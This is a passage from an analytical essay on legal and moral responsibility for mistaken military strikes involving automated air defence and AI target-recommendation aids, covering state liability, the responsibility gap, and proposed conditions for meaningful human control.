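A state can be responsible for a mistaken strike even if nobody is guilty. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. The acts of a state's armed forces count as its own, and a state that breaks its obligations owes "full reparation". That can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation, and acknowledging the wrong.

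State responsibility fits mistaken strikes better than criminal law does. A state can breach the duty to verify because ten people each did a slightly inadequate job, and the victims do not have to prove what any of those people was thinking. Milanovic concluded that Iran was responsible for violating the human rights of the people on Flight 752 even if its forces had made an honest mistake, because the mistake was unreasonable. He relied on human rights law because the law of war applies only during armed conflict, and Iran was not fighting any of the countries concerned.

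The main weakness is enforcement, since the World Court can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Governments therefore often prefer *ex gratia* payments. Another problem is that a reasonable mistake may break no rule and so create no duty to pay, although the victims have lost just as much.

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposes making states pay for serious violations of the law of war that autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing an accident, for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove fault. Her model is the modern tort law that courts developed in response to the Industrial Revolution, when machines began injuring large numbers of strangers.

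Crootof's proposal was meant for weapons that select and attack targets without human direction, but it would also suit decision aids. Relatives of the people in the invented clinic would not need to know who had seen the error rate. The government, which had the records, could then decide whether to punish someone or fix the system. It would also have a financial reason to pay ten analysts for a day.

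Strict liability would not remove all the unfairness that troubled Judge Reinhardt in the Flight 655 case, because the families of people killed beside a lawful target might still get nothing. States have also shown little interest in liability schemes of this kind. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental and similar cross-border damage, but few have come into force. The Flight 655 settlement took nearly eight years, but it shows that a government can compensate victims without convicting anyone.

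### Repeated mistakes as a failure of the institution

Courts and investigators usually examine one strike at a time, so they may miss a cause that recurs. Hathaway and Khan analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, had obtained the assessments by suing the Pentagon. They found that staff had repeatedly misidentified targets, failed to notice civilians, underestimated explosions from stored weapons, or not foreseen that people would enter the area.

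The investigations also repeatedly relied on short or unsuitable video and ignored public information, and they often left units to examine their own strikes. As far as Hathaway and Khan knew, no American service member had ever faced criminal responsibility for a mistaken strike.

The article argues that an institution can be reckless even if none of its individual attacks is reckless. If commanders know that a certain kind of error keeps killing civilians and could reasonably prevent it, their failure to do so puts more people at unjustified risk. The legal basis would be Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. Hathaway developed this proposal alone because Khan took no part in the recommendations, to keep her independence as a journalist.

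The proposal extends existing law, and states may resist it. The United States has already objected to the ICRC's view that the same article obliges states to ensure that their partners obey the law. The 1,300 assessments also cannot show how often American strikes went wrong, because they cover only attacks that led to a complaint or report. But a pattern among known mistakes shows which errors need attention, and an armed force can start correcting them without a precise error rate.

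Hathaway thinks that prosecuting more individuals would do little to fix a faulty system, but she still suggests disciplining people who fail to keep records of strikes and holding targeting staff accountable if their estimates of civilian deaths are repeatedly too low. These failures are easier to judge than a single decision under fire, and punishing poor record-keeping is unlikely to make a crew hesitate when a missile is approaching.

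The Patriot programme fits this argument well, because tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft before it killed anyone in 2003. The Belgrade bombing fits less well, because the CIA had no series of earlier strikes of its own to learn from.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that its programmers never wrote and its users cannot inspect. As it becomes freer to change its own behaviour, programmers and users lose control over it, so there are weaker grounds for blaming them.

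Matthias's argument works best for a single surprising error and is weaker when people know roughly how often a machine fails. A commander who can't predict which of 240 recommendations are wrong may still know that about 12 are, and can reasonably be held responsible for using the list anyway. The Israeli military reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. If so, people could be responsible for accepting that error rate without understanding each score.

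Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they cannot control choices it makes on its own. The commanding officer does not choose its targets. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be accountable for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

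This problem can also arise with a decision aid, even though a person approves each target. Someone who has 30 seconds and no other evidence has little more control than Sparrow's commanding officer. The first officer in the worked example formally made the decision but deserves almost no blame, so an inquiry that stopped with her would leave a gap in responsibility.

### Can commanders and institutions answer for it?

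One reply to Sparrow is that a commander is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. People commonly blame someone who takes an unjustified risk, even if they could not foresee exactly who would be hurt. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be shared among the commanders and developers who set the conditions in which they operate. This reply is persuasive if the commander knew about the risk or could have found out. The invented commander who knew both the error rate and the workload deserves blame even if no court could convict him.

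The reply fails if the commander had good reason to trust the system. Suppose years of honest testing had found one error in a million, and the first wartime error killed a family. The commander, operator and maker might all have acted well. If so, nobody would be to blame, just as nobody is to blame for a mechanical failure that no one could have foreseen. The state could still owe the victims' relatives an explanation and money.

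The people involved in the real strikes described so far were less innocent than that. On the *Gettysburg*, for example, sailors had seen the ship's identification systems fail for weeks, and the difficulty was in dividing the blame among people who had tolerated known faults.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued instead that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that finding someone to blame is less important. This is a useful test for the Patriot deployments, where automatic operation protected soldiers from missiles by putting friendly aircrews in greater danger. According to Nathan White's father, the Army had not warned the pilots. Fairness and blame are closely connected here, because someone decided not to issue the warning.

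Others would hold the institution morally responsible. An armed force can keep records, admit a wrong, pay compensation and change its procedures long after the people involved have left. It can also cause harm that no member could have prevented alone. Critics worry that blaming an institution lets its leaders escape blame. Tenet, for example, kept his post after Belgrade. Holding the institution responsible for compensation and reform is fair, but it is a poor substitute for asking which leaders knew about a problem and had the power to fix it.

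### Elish and the nearest human

Madeleine Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator of an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on operator error, although automation and confusing displays had limited what the operators could understand.

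In military cases, investigators can trace an error to the operator more easily than to the designer, because the operator's button press gives them a name, a time and a recorded act, while the design decision may be 20 years old and the work of a committee. The official report on the *Vincennes*, for instance, concentrated on Captain Rogers and his crew and never named RCA. Contractor immunity, where it applies, makes the imbalance worse by keeping the maker out of court.

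But Rogers's case also shows the limits of Elish's argument, because the investigation excused him and he kept his command. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado and the airmen who bombed the embassy in Belgrade also escaped punishment. In these cases, blame mostly fell on no one, rather than on the nearest person. Armed forces often have reason to protect their operators, because punishing them could make others hesitate and prompt awkward questions about the operators' orders.

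Elish's argument applies better when a government needs somebody to punish. The commander of the Iranian missile launcher received by far the longest sentence over Flight 752. He had more control than the people Elish describes, since he could have obeyed the rule against firing without permission. But he had no say over whether airliners flew past his launcher that morning. He could deserve punishment for firing and still have taken the blame for other people's decision to let them fly.

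## What meaningful human control would require of AI target recommendation

Blaming an operator for a mistaken strike is fair only if the operator had real control over the attack. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have argued for more than a decade about how much control a person must have, mostly in relation to weapons that choose their own targets. Decision aids raise the same question, but less obviously, because a person always approves the attack.

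### From Article 36 to tracking and tracing

Bode and Watts recount that Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on the British government's policy. The group later argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no meaningful control. The phrase spread through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, although governments did not agree on what it meant.

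The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and set two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by changing a fact and asking whether the output would change. Suppose commanders want to attack barracks but not schools. If a barracks becomes a school and the aid still recommends it, as happened in Minab, the aid is not tracking their reasons, even if the software works as its programmers intended.

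Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Having the right rank or pressing the button does not meet this requirement without that understanding.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. In the invented clinic case, the commander knew both the error rate and the officer's workload and understood the danger, so the deaths trace to him and an inquiry could blame him. But the process failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the difference between a clinic and a command post. If it had, the people in the clinic would have been saved.

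This theory suits target recommendation well because it can treat people, software and databases as parts of one system, and because it allows the person in control to be far from the trigger. But it does not specify how responsive the system must be or how much anyone must understand, so an inspector could not apply it without more specific tests.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control". Since 2012 it has required that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment over the use of force. A commander can exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack. As Just Security explains, operators do not have to control the weapon constantly, but they and whoever authorises its use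 must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

An article on The Cove compares the wording that American allies use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" but also refers to meaningful human control, and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

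A flexible standard has some merit, for the same reason that the legal duty to verify targets varies with the time available. But if an armed force decides only after a strike what level of judgment was appropriate, it is hard to see how anyone could fall short. "Meaningful" control is no more precise than "appropriate" judgment, and the choice between them probably matters less than stating beforehand what the operator must know and be able to do.

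### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts studied how much human control armed forces already accept in practice. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined in detail how people worked with four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems with automated features.

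Bode and Watts found that as militaries gave more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. The remaining human role was "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may do very little for hours and then have seconds to notice an error and understand the machine well enough to correct it. Each new automated feature removed a little more of the operator's part in the decision. Bode and Watts argue that, over decades, militaries came to regard this reduced role as appropriate, although no government had announced it as a policy.

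They worry that this unspoken standard will weaken any treaty. If diplomats agree to require human control but armed forces think a Patriot crew in 2003 already had it, the treaty will change little.

There is strong evidence that the operator's role shrank, including Hawley's history of Patriot. It is harder to show that minimal control came to seem normal, because a catalogue of technical features does not record what officers consider acceptable. The four systems studied in detail were chosen for their failures, so they cannot show how often a supervising crew catches an error. After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army added a consent control but changed its training little, which is mixed evidence on whether minimal control had come to seem normal. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries have made some tactical changes, but find no deeper reassessment of whether to keep adding automation.

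Bode and Watts propose a treaty under which anyone using a weapon that selects targets must understand how it does so, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices and abort an attack. They treat control at the moment of use, rather than during research and development, as decisive. This makes sense for air defence, where the aircraft appears only minutes before the shot, but less sense for target lists. Before the Belgrade and Minab strikes, people had months or years to correct a database, but in the last few minutes the operators had little chance of discovering the mistake.

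### Six conditions that an inspector could check

The mistaken strikes suggest six specific conditions for meaningful human control, which an inspector could check from records and interviews. Time, an independent source and the power to refuse allow human reasons to change the outcome. The other three help connect a death to people who understood the risk.

| Condition | Failure it answers | Who would bear the duty | Cost in speed |
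|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time per decision | Lavender approvals that reportedly took about 20 seconds | The commander who sets the size of the target list | High for long lists |
| An information source independent of the aid | Belgrade's target and no-strike databases, which shared an outdated address | The commander of the targeting staff | Minutes or hours per target |
| Known error rates | Patriot crews whose training left out the test results | The maker measures them; the commander tells operators | Weeks or months before deployment |
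| Power to refuse without penalty | The CIA's lack of a regular way to challenge the embassy target | Everyone in command above the operator | A delay after each refusal |
| A named owner for the data | The 2019 note on the Minab school, which never reached the target database | The agency that runs the database | Little, if the agency keeps records current |
| Logs that outsiders can inspect | The Patriot battalion's broken data recorders | The maker builds them; the commander preserves them | Almost none |

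A minimum checking time per target in practice limits the number of targets. At two hours per site, a commander with 50 analysts who wants to attack 1,000 sites on the first day must start checking a working week earlier or find more analysts. A fixed minimum would make no sense in missile defence. Rules could instead require commanders to show in exercises that crews can complete certain checks, such as comparing a track's speed with a missile's, before they must fire. If crews cannot do this, the commander would have to reduce the risk in advance, for instance by narrowing the criteria for a hostile label.

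Extra time helps little if the operator has nothing new to look at. Two sources are independent only if an error in one would not automatically appear in the other, and an inspector can check this by tracing where each got its information. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an independent check that catches four errors in five would leave one wrong target in 1,000. Comparing the target with a copy of the same record would leave one in 200, however many times staff repeated the comparison. Staff also need a rule for when sources disagree, as they did at Kunduz. It could require them to postpone any non-urgent attack until someone has explained the difference.

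To meet the condition on error rates, an operator would need to know what share of the current recommendations are wrong. A maker's general accuracy figure would not be enough, because that share depends on the kind of target, the local conditions and how rare real targets are. Low error rates also take a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, testers would have to check about 3,000 recommendations without finding an error. If the maker updates the model every few weeks, testers may have to repeat much of this work. Until they finish, a commander can honestly give operators only a range for the error rate.

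The power to refuse a recommendation is hard to protect, because a penalty can be as informal as a poor evaluation or a quota that a careful operator fails to meet. Records would at least show whether anyone uses that power. If operators approve every recommendation from an aid known to make mistakes, either they cannot see the errors or they do not feel free to reject them. The protection has to cover honest refusals that prove mistaken, since otherwise operators will refuse only when they are certain. A commander could still reassign someone who rejected nearly everything.

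The owner of the data needs the authority to withdraw a doubtful record from the target list until someone rechecks it. Records could carry an expiry date, so that the aid stops recommending a building that nobody has checked for years. Rechecking would be mostly peacetime work. If a database held 10,000 sites and each took two hours to recheck, an annual review would need 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time analysts.

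A useful log would show what the aid recommended, which records it relied on, how old they were, and which version of the software was running. It would also show what the operator opened and for how long, so investigators would not have to rely on memory. The log must also cover commanders and makers, including who set the pace and who approved an update, or an inquiry would concentrate on the operator. Outside reviewers could be congressional staff, like those who reviewed the Belgrade documents, rather than the general public. The main drawback of outside review is still the risk to secrecy, because every additional reader might expose intelligence sources.

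### What the American rules cover

Directive 3000.09 is mainly a rule about weapons. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, requires testing, and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to concerns about autonomous weapons, including accountability.

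The directive gives little guidance on how an operator should choose a target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that can engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator", according to Just Security. A bomb aimed at a building that Maven recommended and an officer approved seems to meet this definition, whether the officer spent two hours or 20 seconds on the decision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. Just Security notes that AI already advises on decisions before a weapon is aimed, which challenges a policy built around the weapon.

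The Pentagon may have changed some of this, because President Trump ordered it in June 2026 to update the directive by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is broader than the directive because it applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, including decision aids. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard testing methods and training that covers AI's limitations. It also bars companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help officials know which version they had tested. Its section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties, privacy and free speech, but does not mention responsibility for mistaken strikes.

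Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum more favourably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, thinks the memorandum's emphasis on the chain of command would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously. He adds that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. The handling of the Kabul and Minab strikes gives some reason for doubt, because the command that carried out each strike also had much influence over what followed.

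A draft defence bill comes closer to the six conditions. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The relevant provisions deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to an aid that only recommends targets, depending on how the final text defines the systems covered. They would require records of target selection data and logic and a way for people to intervene, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that systems worked in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

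The draft provisions that the Arms Control Association describes set no minimum time for decisions and do not protect operators who refuse. The draft also treats recommending a target as less serious than deciding to fire. It would ban AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. As of June, the draft had passed only the committee, which had also incorporated large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

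### The ICRC and the United Nations talks

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The 2021 proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they do not cover decision aids whose recommendations a person has to approve. In other papers, the ICRC argues that those aids should support human judgement about attacks and not replace it.

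A UN group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems on 4 September 2026. It covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A decision aid that needs a person's approval appears to fall outside this description.

The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the boundary is so clear. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he points out that an earlier draft covered only technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that supplies a missile battery with data would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The new text refers to components "operating together", and its scope depends on what the combination can do. Sari thinks that software analysing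 sensor data might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because its output could feed one. States might then have to review its legality as they do for new weapons. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, so it is unclear whether governments intended this.

On Sari's reading, whether a target-recommendation system is covered could depend on what it is connected to. If its list goes to officers and no weapon can fire until they approve, a person intervenes in every attack. If the same list could also go directly to drones that attack on their own, the network as a whole might be an autonomous weapon, even if a commander always required approval.

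On 21 November, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision requires consensus. A country that relies on targeting software could therefore block any definition that covered that software. The talks seem unlikely to produce a binding rule soon on aids that only recommend targets.

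### When the machine is more accurate

Requiring a human check can lead to more deaths if the machine is faster and more accurate than the person. Suppose an air defence system in automatic mode stops 99 of every 100 missiles, and requiring the crew's consent lowers this to 95 because they sometimes react too late. Each missile that gets through kills 20 people. The system also mislabels one in 1,000 friendly flights, each carrying two people, and a crew that must consent catches 90% of these errors.

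In an attack with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, requiring consent would cause about 80 deaths and prevent about two. With the nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights of the 2003 campaign in Iraq, it would cause about seven deaths and prevent about 74. These numbers are invented, apart from the missiles and flights of 2003, but they show that whether the rule saves lives overall can depend on the war. Requiring commanders to justify and record their use of automatic mode would therefore be better than forbidding it. Bode and Watts would not allow weapons to exceed the limits set by their conditions, which, if strictly applied, could rule out automatic mode even during a heavy missile attack.

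The argument from speed is weaker for a planned attack on a building, though people can still die if the enemy uses the delay to attack. The argument from accuracy still applies. The officers on the *Vincennes* and the gunship crew at Kunduz both acted contrary to correct information in their systems, so a person who overrules a machine on an impression can make matters worse. That is a good reason to give operators the power to stop a planned attack but not to choose a different target. If the crew at Kunduz had needed fresh approval for the building they preferred, someone might have compared it with the no-strike list.

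Anyone who relies on a machine's superior accuracy should have to demonstrate it. The White House memorandum asserts that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but cites no evidence. Logs and measured error rates could provide that evidence. If they showed over several campaigns that reviewers of a certain kind of target rejected many correct recommendations and hardly any wrong ones, a lighter review of those targets would be reasonable. The commander who chose it would be responsible for accepting the remaining errors.

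### A person who is there to take the blame

A rule that a human must approve each target could also be used to shield everyone except that human from blame. A commander could comply by merely having a junior officer sign off on every strike. The officer would prevent few errors but would give investigators someone to hold responsible. Bode and Watts think that operators of air defence systems are already "set up to fail", though not on purpose, and Elish expects the nearest human to absorb the blame in such situations.

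One way to prevent this would be to make blame depend on the conditions under which the officer approved the target. If superiors gave the officer too little time, no independent source or a false error rate, and this contributed to the mistake, an inquiry would treat the approval as the superiors' own and begin with whoever set up the process. The officer would still be responsible for using the means available. An analyst who had two hours and a recent photograph but never opened it could not excuse herself by saying that nobody had told her the error rate.

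Commanders might respond by making operators certify that they had enough time. Logs would make such certificates less useful by recording the actual time and workload. A harder problem is that the armed force itself would usually decide whether the conditions had been met, so at least some of the people who inspect the logs must be outside the chain of command.

In some situations, commanders cannot meet the conditions. A missile-defence crew with only seconds to object to an automatic launch, for example, has very little control. The crew could still watch for obvious mistakes, but the main responsibility would belong to the commander who chose to use automatic mode at that place and time.
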